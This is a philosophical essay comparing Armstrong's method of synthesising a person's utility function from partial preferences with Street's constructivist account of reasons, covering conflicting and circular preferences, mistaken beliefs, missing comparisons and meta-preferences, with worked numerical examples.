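Levy's main objection to Street concerns a conflict that depth can't settle. You judge that you ought to have lunch, and the café offers soup and salad. You judge that you ought to order the soup rather than the salad, and also that you ought to order the salad rather than the soup, although you know you can't have both. You hold both judgments at once, so you aren't just undecided. Neither judgment is deep, and they are about equally strong.

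On Levy's reading of Street, such a direct contradiction means that neither state is a genuine judgment, just as the traveller who saw no reason to fly didn't really judge that she should get to Rome. These failed judgments can't give you any reasons. Yet you seem to have some reason to order the soup and some to order the salad, since both are nourishing and pleasant. Levy calls the result normative indeterminacy and thinks it is highly implausible.

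Levy considers several replies Street could make. She might suggest that judging you *ought* to have the soup includes judging that you have *some* reason to have it. Levy replies that only a genuine judgment could include another, and you have failed to make one. She might instead start from your coherent judgment that you ought to have lunch. But soup is not a necessary means to lunch, because salad would do. Extending her principle to sufficient means would again imply that the hungry woman acquires a reason to kill herself.

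Street could make an exception for means the person judges she has no reason to take. The hungry woman would then have no reason to kill herself, while you would still have some reason to choose each dish. Levy objects that the same exception would have to apply to necessary means. A traveller who didn't realise she had to fly to get to Rome might reasonably judge that she had no reason to board a plane, and would then lose her reason to go to Rome. He sees no principled basis for treating the cases differently.

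This seems the weakest step in his argument. Someone who rejects one sufficient means can still pursue her end in another way, but someone who rejects a necessary means cannot achieve it. That difference could justify an exception for sufficient means only. Street would still have to show that the amended principle is part of what judging is, and was not added just to handle this case.

Levy also considers the argument that, because having soup or salad is a necessary means to having lunch in this café, you have a reason to have one or the other. Street might add that a reason to do one of two things gives you some reason to do each. Levy thinks this addition fails, as the principle about sufficient means does, because someone who judged that she ought to have lunch or kill herself to get rid of her hunger would acquire a slight reason to kill herself.

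Even without the addition, you have a reason to order one of the two dishes. Levy grants in a footnote that Street can derive this much. This makes the indeterminacy less alarming, because Street can tell you to pick a dish and isn't committed to approving if you go without lunch. But she can't explain why the soup's being nourishing gives you a reason to order the soup in particular if you have made no genuine judgment that it does.

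Street's remaining option is to accept the result. She already accepts surprising verdicts about people with strange but perfectly coherent values, and says the verdicts seem less odd once we fully understand such people. Levy thinks this won't work for the diner, who is confused and needs guidance. Street also can't dismiss the case as unrealistic, since she holds that a theory of value must deal with hypothetical cases.

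Beth doesn't know about the peanuts, so both of her judgments can be genuine. Neither Levy nor Berker pursues the question of what happens if she finds out and still insists on both. She would then be in much the same position as the diner, but it would be strange if learning the truth took away her reason to protect her life. Street should probably say that Beth's deep judgment survives and only the shallow one fails to be genuine. In that case, a conflict held in full awareness doesn't always disqualify both judgments, and it does so in the café only because neither is deeper.

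In the synthesis, if each of the opposing preferences has weight 1 and you prefer either dish to no lunch with weight 5, the soup and the salad both score 5 above no lunch. A machine would therefore order either. Street could recommend the same in practice, but the synthesis gives each dish its own value, while Street's account, on Levy's reading, supports only the choice of one or the other.

### Preferences that run in a circle

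A conflict can also involve three preferences, no two of which conflict by themselves. Suppose a woman prefers living in a city to a village, a village to a suburb, and a suburb to a city. If each preference has weight 1, the least-energy method gives all three places the same utility, so none of her preferences affects the ranking.

If her preference for the city over the village has weight 3 instead, perhaps because of her work, the energy is

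3 × (3 − (a − b))² + (1 − (b − c))² + (1 − (c − a))²

where a, b and c are the utilities of the three places. Setting b = 0, the minimum is at a = 16/7 and c = 8/7. The resulting order is city, suburb, village. This keeps her strong preference but reverses both weak ones, since it puts the suburb above the village and the city above the suburb. Dropping either weak preference would have made the other two consistent. The example and its solution are not Armstrong's, but they follow from his formula, and the same reversal occurs for any weight above 1 on the strong preference.

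This happens because the squared penalty penalises two moderate errors less than one large error, so the method divides the mismatch evenly between the weak preferences, which happens to reverse both. Minimising absolute errors would keep the full gap of 3 between the city and the village, but the suburb's utility could then lie anywhere from 1 below the village's to 1 above the city's with the same total error. It would therefore permit a ranking that respected one of the weak preferences, but would not select it.

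Declaring one judgment mistaken looks better here, but Street's rule doesn't determine which. It applies to only two judgments at a time, and Berker says that handling conflicts among three or more will require further changes to her account. A natural extension would be to give up the shallowest judgment in the circle. If the woman's two weak judgments are equally shallow, she has to choose which to give up. The city comes first if she gives up the judgment that the suburb beats the city, and the suburb comes first if she gives up the judgment that the village beats the suburb.

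Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, describe the same danger in voting. In a long loop that includes all the candidates, any candidate can win if someone removes the comparisons it loses. Averaging avoids this arbitrary choice but overrules preferences that the woman could have kept.

### Measuring what the synthesis discards

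HodgeRank is the ranking method that Jiang, Lim and colleagues introduced. It splits a set of comparisons into a consistent part, which a single scale of utilities can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which no scale can. The two parts add up to the original comparisons, and their weighted squares add up to the total, so one can calculate what share of the comparisons is cyclic. With the weights from the energy formula, the woman's preferences about where to live split like this:

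| Preference | Gap it specifies | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| City over village (weight 3) | 3 | 16/7 | 5/7 |
| Village over suburb (weight 1) | 1 | −8/7 | 15/7 |
| Suburb over city (weight 1) | 1 | −8/7 | 15/7 |

The weighted total of the squared gaps is 3 × 3² + 1² + 1² = 29. The cyclic part accounts for 75/7 of this, or about 37 percent. If the three comparisons counted equally in the fit, the cyclic share would be about 76 percent. Either way, U_H keeps only the consistent part. In the circle where every preference has weight 1, the cyclic share is 100 percent, while the five preferences about how to spend a Saturday evening were only about 7 percent cyclic. These figures would give a designer good reason to trust the ranking of evenings more than the ranking of homes.

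The original method would miss a conflict like the one in the café. Xu and colleagues point out that it first averages all comparisons between the same two options, so the preferences for soup and for salad would average to zero. Their version, designed for comparisons from many paid workers, keeps each comparison separate and adds a component for disagreements about the same pair. Armstrong's formula also counts each preference separately, so the café conflict leaves an energy of 2.

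Xu and colleagues also separate out position bias, such as home advantage in sport. This could be useful for one-step hypotheticals, because a diner who picks whichever dish the question mentions first will seem to prefer both soup to salad and salad to soup, even though she may have no conflict about lunch.

How much it matters to discard the cyclic part depends on its source. Xu and colleagues treat it as mainly noise and outliers, which is reasonable when careless paid strangers are comparing pictures. But Jiang and colleagues warn that cycles need not be errors. Like the person choosing between boxes of ornaments, the woman may be judging by several criteria, such as work, character and quiet. Her cycle would then be evidence of what she values, and the machine should ask her how these criteria compare before it averages her answers.

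### Compromise and ambivalence

Armstrong thinks contradictory preferences are a less serious problem than they seem. He says preferences are very rarely utterly opposed and some compromise is almost always available. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. He also mentions communities, such as BDSM, that are designed to balance desires for risk and safety.

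A weighted sum can find such compromises without a special rule. Suppose that, to the altruist, helping people is worth 10, a full outlet for violence is worth 4, and the partial outlet of gaming is worth 3. Charity alone scores 10, charity with gaming scores 13, and killing someone scores at most 4 because it sacrifices the altruism. The numbers are invented, but they show why the best outcome need not satisfy either preference completely. Beth's peanut-free chili is an even better compromise because it gives her everything she wants.

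These compromises come from finding another option. When there isn't one, averaging only adjusts the numbers for the existing options. The diner could perhaps have half a bowl of soup and half a salad, but someone torn about having a child can't split the choice that way. Spending more time with her nieces might satisfy some of her wishes, but it wouldn't settle whether to have a child.

Street might also support the altruist's compromise, but for a different reason. If the altruist judges that his murderous urge gives him no reason to hurt anyone, he has nothing to balance against his charity. But he may judge that the frustration of resisting the urge is a reason to find a harmless outlet. The gaming then helps him manage an urge he rejects, and a treatment that removed the urge would work just as well. A simple weighted sum instead counts the urge as something to satisfy.

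Feldman and Hazlett use the decision about having a child to defend ambivalence. On their definition, someone is ambivalent if she wants something to happen and wants it not to happen, and doesn't judge either outcome better. A recovering addict who still craves drugs isn't ambivalent, because he judges it best not to take them. Someone deciding whether to have a child may want both a family to care for and her freedom, and see that each is a good reason. She can eventually choose, even by tossing a coin, and remain ambivalent.

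Feldman and Hazlett argue that it is fitting to desire whatever is good in some respect. Having a child and not having one are both good in some respects, so it is fitting to desire both. Someone who wanted only one would be missing what is good about the other. Feldman and Hazlett distinguish this ambivalence from indifference, which is more like suspending judgment and makes sense when it is unclear whether something is good or bad. The ambivalent person can see clearly that having a child would be good in some respects and bad in others.

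The synthesis loses this distinction. It gives the two options the same utility whether the woman's preferences for and against having a child each have weight 10 or she has no preference about children at all. The energy left after the fit is 2,000 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a machine that kept the energy as well as U_H could distinguish the cases and determine when to leave the decision to her. The cyclic share alone wouldn't be enough, because it is 100 percent both for her dilemma and for the choice between soup and salad, which leaves an energy of only 2.

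Feldman and Hazlett give four situations in which it is reasonable to leave a conflict unresolved. In one, the options seem equally good, so equal utilities are the right description. In another, the values can't be compared, and equal utilities would wrongly imply that they can. In a third, the person can't tell which option is better, and a range of possible utilities would describe her position more accurately than a single number. In the last, the choice would change her values. Having a child could do this, and a U_H built from her preferences beforehand would judge the outcome only by the values she had then.

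Harry Frankfurt holds that a person should ideally be wholehearted, meaning that the desires she identifies with do not conflict. On his view, she can overcome ambivalence by ceasing to identify with one side. Feldman and Hazlett reply that this may only turn an inner conflict into a struggle against a desire that now feels alien, and that it may also betray something she values. If she is committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line, siding completely with one means abandoning part of who she is.

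This reply also poses a problem for Street's answer to Berker, since the woman may identify equally with two deep commitments. But her ambivalence is less of a problem for Street than the confused diner is. The woman judges that she has some reason to have a child and some reason not to, rather than conclusive reason for both, and these two judgments can withstand scrutiny together. Street can therefore agree with Feldman and Hazlett that nothing has gone wrong, and she doesn't have to replace the woman's two sets of reasons with a tie.

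### Strong preferences and central ones

Armstrong's weights correspond fairly well to the strength of a judgment in Street's rule, but nothing in his formula corresponds directly to centrality. This matters most when a strong attitude has little to do with the rest of a person's outlook. Suppose a man is furious with his neighbour about a hedge and wants to humiliate him, with weight 8, but also has a quieter preference for treating him decently, with weight 3. The least-energy rule favours humiliation by 5. But his judgment that he should treat people decently may support how he brings up his children, deals with colleagues and keeps his promises, while none of his other judgments depend on the quarrel. Street's rule could then favour decency.

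The counting that protected Beth's life may not help the man. His preferences about his children and colleagues support the value of decency, but they don't compare outcomes for the neighbour, so they don't affect the gap between humiliating him and treating him well. They would matter only if the machine classified all of them as instances of a general preference for decency, gave that preference more weight because it appeared so often, and applied it to the hedge. The same operation could mistakenly turn a hundred reports of liking chili into one overwhelming preference. To tell the cases apart, the machine would need information on which preferences support which others, as well as how many there are.

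The man's mental models may contain some of that information, if they represent why he wants to treat his children fairly and not just that he does. The machine would also need a way to weigh centrality against strength. In the passage Berker quotes, Street makes depth depend on both but doesn't say how to combine them. If the man's anger were strong enough, her rule, too, might favour humiliation, and what it is to value something doesn't seem to determine how strong the anger would have to be.

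## False beliefs and missing preferences

Even a person whose values don't conflict can have preferences that depend on a false belief about the world. Armstrong and Street correct such mistakes in similar ways. They differ more over questions on which a person has no view, because U_H ranks every outcome, while Street's definition may give no answer.

### Keeping the aim and dropping the means

Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to bring them happiness and respect. The synthesis counts this as a preference for happiness and respect. If the relationship would bring neither, a machine acting on U_H would steer them away from it. The synthesis removes or qualifies other preferences that have false premises. Someone who wants to ban logging because they believe trees can think would keep only a preference for banning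 it if trees could think.

People also make mistakes about their own feelings. Someone may imagine that a promotion will bring years of satisfaction, although people tend to get used to good fortune. Armstrong treats the preference for the promotion as factually wrong to the extent that it rests on this mistake. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes a smaller mistake, in which a person who wants apples today expects to want them tomorrow but will actually want oranges. A one-step hypothetical about tomorrow's fruit would give the wrong answer. The post presents this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

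Street's account gives much the same results. Schwartz and Velasco discuss Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. On Street's view, Ann has a reason to buy one because it would help her count, just as the traveller has a reason to fly to Rome without knowing that she must. Conversely, if calculators were useless for counting grass and Ann believed she had a reason to buy one, her belief would not withstand scrutiny.

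In *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, Levy explains that Street needs principles that override confused judgments, because people's judgments are prone to confusion but their reasons seem more robust. He thinks her principles succeed with some confusions and fail with others, such as the diner's confusion over soup and salad. Ann's mistake is a simple factual one, which Street can handle easily.

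Facts about calculators enter the two accounts at different points. U_H doesn't have to include Ann's need for a calculator. It only has to rank worlds where she counts more grass above worlds where she counts less. A machine that has information about calculators can then infer that she should have one. On Street's account, Ann herself has a reason to get a calculator, whether or not anyone ever discovers it. That reason depends on what is actually true, whereas a machine can only correct Ann's beliefs using its own information. If the machine had false information that calculators couldn't add, it would "correct" a sound preference.

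A constructivist could also let reasons depend on the person's beliefs. Schwartz and Velasco's definition of "ought" starts from a set containing both Ann's plans and her beliefs. She ought to buy a calculator if she buys one in every world where her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans. If she wrongly believes that she can't count grass without a calculator, the definition seems to imply that she ought to buy a useless one. But Schwartz and Velasco also say she has a reason to do something if doing it makes an outcome she values more probable. If this probability depends on the facts, she has no reason to buy the calculator, even though she ought to. They don't discuss this case, but they could avoid the result by admitting only true beliefs to the set. Street avoids it by using the facts.

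### Telling a means from an end

The dating example assumes the machine knows the relationship is only a means. Armstrong writes elsewhere that people don't distinguish well between what they want for its own sake and what they want for its effects, so the machine can't just ask them.

Because a partial preference varies only one feature, it could be used to test whether someone wants a thing for its own sake, though Armstrong does not present it as a test. Suppose a woman wants to be with Tom. The machine could ask whether she would still prefer to be with him if she would be equally happy and respected without him. If she wouldn't, she wants him only as a means. But she probably imagines being happy with Tom, and she may be unable to imagine being with him without that happiness. After years of pursuing him, she may also have come to want him for his own sake.

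Mistaking an end for a means, or a means for an end, can be serious. If the woman loves Tom himself, a machine that recorded only her desire for happiness and respect would register no loss if it replaced him with someone more agreeable. A traveller, by contrast, is pleased to reach the departure gate because she expects a holiday to follow. If the machine recorded being at the gate as something she valued in itself, it could score well by keeping her there.

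Armstrong works through a harder example, in which he assumes there is no God. A believer thinks it would be good to spend eternity praising God. Armstrong splits this preference into several simpler ones, for humility, holiness, ecstatic feeling and gratitude. The preferences for humility and ecstatic feeling contain no mistake. If the believer feels gratitude only towards God, the machine can delete that preference as an error. But if she is also grateful to her parents and teachers, her general preference for gratitude is sound, and her mistake is applying it to God.

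Armstrong thinks the believer is mainly mistaken about herself. Nobody alive could enjoy praising God forever, so she presumably expects God's presence to transform her desires. Her sense of humour, her favourite films and most of her other quirks would then no longer matter. She hasn't noticed how much of herself would disappear, so she misunderstands what she is imagining.

"Holiness" is more difficult because it has many positive associations, and the believer may value it more than all its components together. Armstrong would rely mainly on the components, reserving her preference for holiness itself for things like her enjoyment of feeling holy. If that preference has weight 8 and the components, such as ritual and transcendence, have a total weight of 5, his method would discard 3 units of what she seems to care about. That is reasonable if those 3 units came from a false belief or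 the word's positive associations. But she may take holiness itself to be a reason for living in a certain way, and her other judgments may support this even if there is no God. On Street's account, there would then be no factual mistake to correct.

Street's form of judgment includes the fact taken to be a reason, which makes it easier to see whether that reason depends on a false belief. If the woman judges that Tom's ability to make her happy is a reason to be with him, and he can't make her happy, that reason disappears. A reason based simply on his being Tom would remain. But people often can't say which judgment they hold, so anyone applying Street's theory to a real person would need much the same evidence as Armstrong's machine.

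Any rule for interpreting that evidence adds to the normative assumptions behind U_H. According to *Conditional meta-preferences*, attempts to supply such assumptions are attempts to define how preferences depend on physical facts. Deciding that the woman's preference for Tom depends on her future happiness is a small example.

### Extending preferences to every possible world

Even after the machine corrects every factual mistake, the person's preferences cover very little. A function could agree with all her partial preferences and still be useless, because it could assign arbitrary numbers to every situation she hadn't considered. This is another form of overfitting. To address it, Armstrong groups similar preferences and extends each group to every possible world.

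The machine groups preferences mainly by their webs of connotations. Unsupervised machine learning can look for these groups without labels. Supervised methods need labels, and Armstrong suggests taking some from meta-preferences. For example, someone who strongly wants to be free of bias has some idea of what bias is, and the machine could use that idea to sort her other preferences.

Armstrong compares the process with a spreadsheet that the blogger Jacob Falkovich used to find a life partner. Falkovich divided his goal into subgoals, compared candidates two at a time on each subgoal, and turned the comparisons into numerical scores. Armstrong's machine starts with the comparisons and has to infer the subgoals from them.

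An extended preference compares all possible worlds, but only on the feature that the original preferences concerned. For example, if a fear of mugging is extended to an aversion to violence and theft, that aversion ranks every world by how much violence and theft it contains. Which world is better overall then depends on all of the person's extended preferences together.

The choice of feature can be difficult. Armstrong considers a preference against artificial genetic modification. If a man objects to particular laboratory techniques, he would accept the same plant produced by selective breeding. But if he is wary of people optimising living things in general, he might not. His past reactions could fit both descriptions, since he may never have thought about breeding a plant to match one from a laboratory. In Street's terms, the question is what he takes to be a reason against modification.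 His other judgments may settle this, for instance if he believes that only untested techniques are dangerous. If they don't, a clustering program will still choose a description, but its choice won't be evidence of his reasons.

### Certainty about extreme situations

Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious. People have no experience of these situations, and their concepts may not apply there. For example, a conscious plant might not be a plant in the ordinary sense. He also warns that when data are sparse, the assumptions built into a model tend to determine its conclusions.

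He reduces the weight even when the person is completely certain. In a footnote, he says the penalty is an assumption of the synthesis and does not describe the person's own confidence. He adds that the machine could equivalently treat the preference as more uncertain.

But the two treatments aren't equivalent in his later formula, where one weight sets both the desired gap and the preference's influence. To use invented numbers, suppose a vegetarian is certain that if plants could suffer, she would rather spare them than eat them, and this preference has weight 10. Her ordinary enjoyment of vegetables, extended to that world, has weight 2 and favours eating them. The least-energy method puts sparing the plants ahead by 8. If the machine cuts the weight of the preference for sparing them from 10 to 1, eating them is ahead by 1. If it cuts only the influence to 1 and keeps the desired gap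 at 10, sparing them is still ahead by 2. Doubt about a preference can therefore have a different effect from recording it as weak.

Street's theory contains no general discount for strange cases. The vegetarian's judgment about conscious plants may follow from her view that suffering matters wherever it occurs, a view that supports much of what she does. If so, the judgment could withstand scrutiny very well. Another person's quick answer about heaven might not withstand it, especially if she also judges that her quick answers about unfamiliar things are unreliable. Many people do judge this, so Armstrong's discount will often give the same result as Street's test. It will be wrong for people whose views about strange cases follow from their views about ordinary ones.

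It is also unclear when the person should give her answer. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers two kinds of evidence, roughly what she would prefer after reaching the distant situation and what she prefers about it now. The preferences she would have there are many steps removed from her present ones, and the machine might influence them along the way. But her present preferences may be wrong for the situation, and she might later resent being bound by them. The post leaves the choice open, in the hope that the synthesis will reach an acceptable outcome either way.

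### Outcomes that no preference connects

Armstrong's least-energy method needs a further rule if some outcomes have no connection to others. He defines two outcomes as linked if a partial preference compares them directly or a chain of such comparisons connects them. This divides the outcomes into separate groups, and the method does not determine where each group stands relative to the others. Armstrong settles this by giving every group the same average utility.

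In the earlier example of five ways to spend a Saturday evening, suppose the person has only two preferences, for the concert over the film and for the dinner over the lecture, each with weight 1. If the common average is 0, the concert and the dinner get ½, and the film and the lecture get −½. The run, which is in neither preference, forms its own group and gets 0. The person has compared only two of the ten pairs of outcomes, and the rule fills in the other eight. For example, it ranks the concert above the lecture and the run above the film, and it makes the concert and the dinner equally good.

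Other rules would fit the same preferences. The table leaves out the run and gives the preference for the concert over the film a weight of 4. The second and third methods, which Armstrong does not propose, align the groups by their worst or best outcomes.

| Outcome | Equal averages | Equal worst outcomes | Equal best outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Film | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Dinner | ½ | 1 | 0 |
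| Lecture | −½ | 0 | −1 |

All three methods put the concert 4 above the film and the dinner 1 above the lecture, so they match both preferences exactly. But they differ on whether the concert beats the dinner and whether the lecture beats the film. Nothing the person has said favours one method over another.

Equal averages can also produce absurd results if the machine misses an obvious preference. Suppose a father prefers his son breaking an arm to breaking a leg, with weight 10, and prefers tea to coffee, with weight 1. The broken arm then gets a utility of 5, higher than the tea's ½. Adding an even worse injury, 10 below the broken leg, would raise the broken arm to 10, because the group's average has to stay the same. The father prefers an ordinary day with either drink to a day when his son is hurt. Recording this preference puts all the outcomes in one group and removes the absurdity.

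A machine that relied only on simple preferences would be most likely to lack comparisons between very different goods. *Simple and composite partial preferences* describes a hypothetical case in which ten firefighters could save a relic said to be part of the True Cross from the fire at Notre-Dame, but with a 10 percent chance that all of them would die. Few people could decide from a single mental picture whether the firefighters should try. They would have to reason about the relic, the firefighters' lives and the size of the risk, which would make the preference composite.

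The rule about averages may become unnecessary if the machine extends all the preferences first. For example, an aversion to violence extended to compare every possible world would link all the worlds into one group. Armstrong has said he is unsure whether the machine must extend preferences before combining them. If it does extend them first, it fills most of the gaps through its choice of how to extend them; otherwise, it fills the gaps by aligning the groups.

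### When nothing follows from the person's judgments

The missing preference between the concert and the lecture may be like the one between law and music. If the person's judgments and the facts neither support nor rule out a preference for the concert, then on the definition Guardo quotes from Street, nothing makes it true that she has more reason to go to the concert. In that case, the machine can't discover an answer by improving its methods. U_H still ranks the concert higher, so the designer has added that ranking.

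A constructivist should look carefully before concluding that nothing follows from a person's judgments. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* reports that Street advises people with conflicting judgments to consult their often implicit views about trade-offs between values, and that she suspects many apparent dilemmas come from a lack of knowledge. The same advice applies to missing preferences. For example, the person may not know that the lecture is about her favourite composer. Once she knows, her existing judgments could give her a reason to go.

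If a gap remains, she may have to make what Street calls a radical choice, one made for no reason. She could toss a coin and go to the lecture without making any mistake. A machine that sent her to the concert wouldn't contradict any of her judgments either, but it would be wrong to say she really preferred the concert. Schwartz and Velasco similarly say that when two options tie, neither is required, but the person must take one of them.

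Their own theory allows some additions. When no option follows strictly from a person's plans and beliefs, they rank the options by how well each satisfies her values. They suggest counting how many strong values each option satisfies, but they require only that deliberation involve some rough ranking function that is independent of the values it ranks. Different functions could rank the concert and the lecture differently, much as different ways of aligning the groups do. A constructivist who wants an answer in every case may therefore need something that the person's values don't supply.

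Armstrong can reasonably reply that a machine sometimes has to act, and that aligning the groups never changes a comparison within a group. The machine could reduce the harm by recording which comparisons it filled in, then asking the person before acting on one of them or leaving the choice to her.

### What counts as a conscious experience

The reader who values positive conscious experience objected that machine learning may be unable to extend some important preferences. He said that deciding which physical systems have such experiences is a very hard philosophical problem. He suggested that people seem to approach such problems by doing philosophy, so a better understanding of what that involves might allow someone to program or teach a machine to do it.

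Armstrong answered that the difficulty belongs to the earlier stage of symbol grounding, not to generalising preferences.

Moving the problem to that stage doesn't make it much easier. Armstrong grounds symbols by prediction, and for wealth the machine can check its predictions against bank balances. There is no agreed way to measure consciousness, so for that it has no comparable check. People associate consciousness with living bodies, brains, speech and cries of pain, which usually occur together. A detailed computer simulation of a brain might have some of these features and lack others. More examples of ordinary people and animals wouldn't show which features matter.

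Armstrong's later work on concept extrapolation addresses this kind of difficulty. Filan's examples are extending the concept of mass after learning about special relativity and deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. These seem to be different kinds of extension. Physicists had theoretical grounds for deciding what to mean by "mass", but there may be no fact about whether the new snack is a hot dog until people decide how to use the term.

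The difference affects what Street could say about the reader who values conscious experience. If there is a fact about whether the simulation is conscious, his judgment already applies to it, and he has a reason to care about its experiences even if nobody ever finds out. His problem is ignorance, like Ann's about calculators. But if his concept doesn't determine whether the simulation counts, and none of his other judgments settles it, his values have a real gap. The machine would have to determine which case holds before it could distinguish discovering what he values from adding to it.

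Armstrong suggests giving ambiguous extreme situations a slightly negative value, so that a machine avoids them unless it has a good reason not to. The machine would then tend not to create simulations that might be conscious, which seems sensible while that question is open. The penalty would be less useful if such simulations already existed and the machine had to decide whether to switch them off.

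## Preferences about preferences

People have preferences about their own preferences as well as about the world. A woman may wish she were more generous, and a man may think that his love of gambling shouldn't affect where he lives. Armstrong's synthesis treats these meta-preferences differently from other preferences, but Street's definition of a reason does not treat them separately. If a person judges that some of her judgments are unreliable, or that one sort should take priority over another, that judgment is part of her evaluative standpoint like any other.

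### Two kinds of meta-preference

An ordinary meta-preference changes the weights of the preferences it concerns, so a wish to be more generous adds weight to preferences for giving money away. A synthesis meta-preference is about how the machine combines preferences. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences to count for more, or want rational argument to settle conflicts between lower ones. Armstrong accepts such wishes only if they concern the method. He accepts "Simple preferences should get extra weight" but not "U_H should be simple", which concerns the finished function.

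Disapproving of a preference is different from having the opposite one. In an earlier attempt at the problem, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong distinguishes wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat, and not wanting to care about one's weight. The third can reduce the desire to be thin to nothing, but can't turn it into a desire to be fat. His later method has the same limit, because it can't give a preference a weight below zero.

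Armstrong isn't sure how sharply meta-preferences differ from ordinary preferences. When he ranked the Star Wars films, he noticed that he wanted to avoid circular preferences, favoured criteria he could defend in public, and hoped to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. The last looked to him more like an ordinary preference. The classification matters in his procedure because an ordinary preference specifies a gap between two outcomes, whereas a meta-preference changes the weights of other preferences. Street can leave the question open, since she would class both kinds simply as judgments, if they qualified as judgments at all.

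### Why the order matters

Armstrong requires each meta-preference to refer only to preferences below it. Suppose a woman wants expensive clothes with weight 6 and wants to be less vain with weight 4. She also thinks she is too hard on herself, and wants her self-critical preferences to count for less, with weight 3. If each meta-preference subtracts its weight from the preference it targets, a machine that starts at the top reduces the wish to be less vain from 4 to 1, and then the preference for clothes from 6 to 5. A machine that started at the bottom would reduce the preference for clothes to 2 before it reduced the wish to be less vain.

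Meta-preferences may form a loop, with no top level to start from. The woman might also regard going easy on herself as a form of vanity, so that each of her two meta-preferences counts against the other. In the 2018 post, Armstrong handled such loops by trying every order and averaging the results. If the wish to be less vain comes first, it keeps its weight of 4 and reduces the other to 0. If the wish to go easier on herself comes first, it keeps its weight of 3 and reduces the other to 1. The averages are 2½ for the wish to be less vain and 1½ for the wish to go easier on herself. Armstrong offers this as a workable method and doesn't claim that it is insightful.

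Averaging weakens meta-preferences even where there is no loop. The method counts only disapproval from values earlier in the order. With only the preference for clothes and the wish to be less vain, the preference falls to 2 if the wish comes first and stays at 6 if it comes second. The average is 4, so the wish has half the effect it should have. The 2019 agenda avoids this by using a fixed order, but it leaves the loops for later work.

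A meta-preference does not always override the preference it is about. In Armstrong's examples, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy. If a soldier's sympathy for a wounded prisoner has weight 9 and the soldier's disapproval of that sympathy has weight 3, subtraction leaves the sympathy at 6. The disapproval would need a weight of at least 9 to remove the sympathy.

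### The sorting robot

Armstrong works through the whole procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*, the post about the robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot also has preferences about the conveyor belt that brings the objects in. It prefers, with weight 2, that a cube be on the floor rather than on the belt. It also prefers, with weight 1, that any object on the belt not move a step to the right, towards the point where it leaves the room for good.

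Since egg weights are 3 lower than cube weights, the weight for an egg on the floor over an egg on the belt would be −1. The robot therefore has no such preference, and no other preference connects an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else. The rule that gives unconnected groups the same average produces strange values here. An egg is worth 2, 1, 0 and −1 on the four squares of the belt from left to right, and −2 once it has left the room. An egg on the floor is worth 0, so a robot with no time left to reach a bin would do better to put an egg at the start of the belt than on the floor. Armstrong says common sense would make the belt values 0, −1, −2 and −3, with −4 for leaving the room.

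The robot then gets two ordinary meta-preferences. The first, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Only two preferences don't involve the bins, and their weights are 2 and 1, so this meta-preference removes both. All the belt values disappear, including a penalty of 4.44 for letting a cube leave the room. A meta-preference of weight 2 can remove this larger penalty because it acts on the weights used to calculate the penalty, not on the penalty itself.

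So the robot's own meta-preference removes the strange values that Armstrong's averaging rule had put into U_H. This was partly luck, because the meta-preference is not about averages.

The same subtraction could do real damage in a human being. Suppose a surgeon half believes that only her work should matter, and this meta-preference has weight 2. She also enjoys walking, crosswords, gossiping with a neighbour and a hundred other small things, each with a weight of 2 or less. The meta-preference reduces each of these to zero, although together they make up much of her life. If the machine first grouped them into a general preference for leisure with weight 15, that preference would keep a weight of 13. The surgeon's attitudes don't determine which description the machine should use. Street's depth rule has a similar difficulty with many small reasons.

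The robot's second meta-preference is that cubes and eggs should matter equally. This meta-preference has weight 1, so it moves the weights on cubes and eggs each by 1 towards their midpoint. The utilities in the second row of the table follow from Armstrong's formula. The last row includes a further adjustment for uncertainty, and its weights are calculated from the utilities he gives.

| Stage | Cube weights (right bin over wrong bin; each comparison with the floor) | Egg weights | Cube in right bin | Egg in right bin |
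|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic preferences | 20; 12 | 17; 9 | 10.46 | 8.60 |
| After the symmetry meta-preference | 19; 11 | 18; 10 | 9.84 | 9.22 |
| After the penalty for uncertainty too | 18; 9 | 17; 8 | 9.00 | 8.40 |

If the wish for symmetry had weight 1½ or more, cubes and eggs would count exactly the same.

Averaging two weights is one way to make them equal. Consider a woman who wants to help her friends with weight 10 and strangers with weight 4, and who thinks, with weight 3, that she should be impartial. The rule sets both weights to 7. She may well have meant that she should care more about strangers without caring any less about her friends. On Street's account, the question would be which of these two changes her other judgments support. Armstrong's machine could ask her which she meant, but the rule, as it works for the robot, averages the weights without that information.

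A meta-preference can also rest on a false expectation. If asked at the start, the robot would say it doesn't matter whether it or the second robot in the room sorts an object, but later it will want to catch up first. Suppose it strongly prefers to go by its later answers and wrongly expects them to match its present ones. The synthesis then uses the answers the robot will actually give. Street would presumably agree, as she does about the traveller who doesn't know that she must fly. If the robot had no such meta-preference, the designer would have to choose between its present and later answers.

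### The default weight

The adjustment in the last row comes from a synthesis meta-preference. The robot would like the machine to subtract each preference's standard deviation, which the basic synthesis ignores, from its weight before combining them. Armstrong doesn't simply grant the wish. He runs the standard synthesis and the penalised one, then mixes the results:

U = (d × U_standard + w × U_penalised) / (d + w)

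Here w is the weight of the robot's meta-preference and d is a default weight for the standard method. Dividing by d + w only changes the scale. For ordinary meta-preferences, the result depends only on how strong they are compared with each other and with the preferences they concern. For synthesis meta-preferences, it also depends on d, which isn't the strength of any preference the robot has.

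In this example, d makes almost no difference. The robot's choices now depend only on the value of a cube relative to an egg, which is 1.067 under the standard method and 1.071 with the penalty. The smallest choice on which the two methods disagree is between sorting 29 cubes and sorting 31 eggs.

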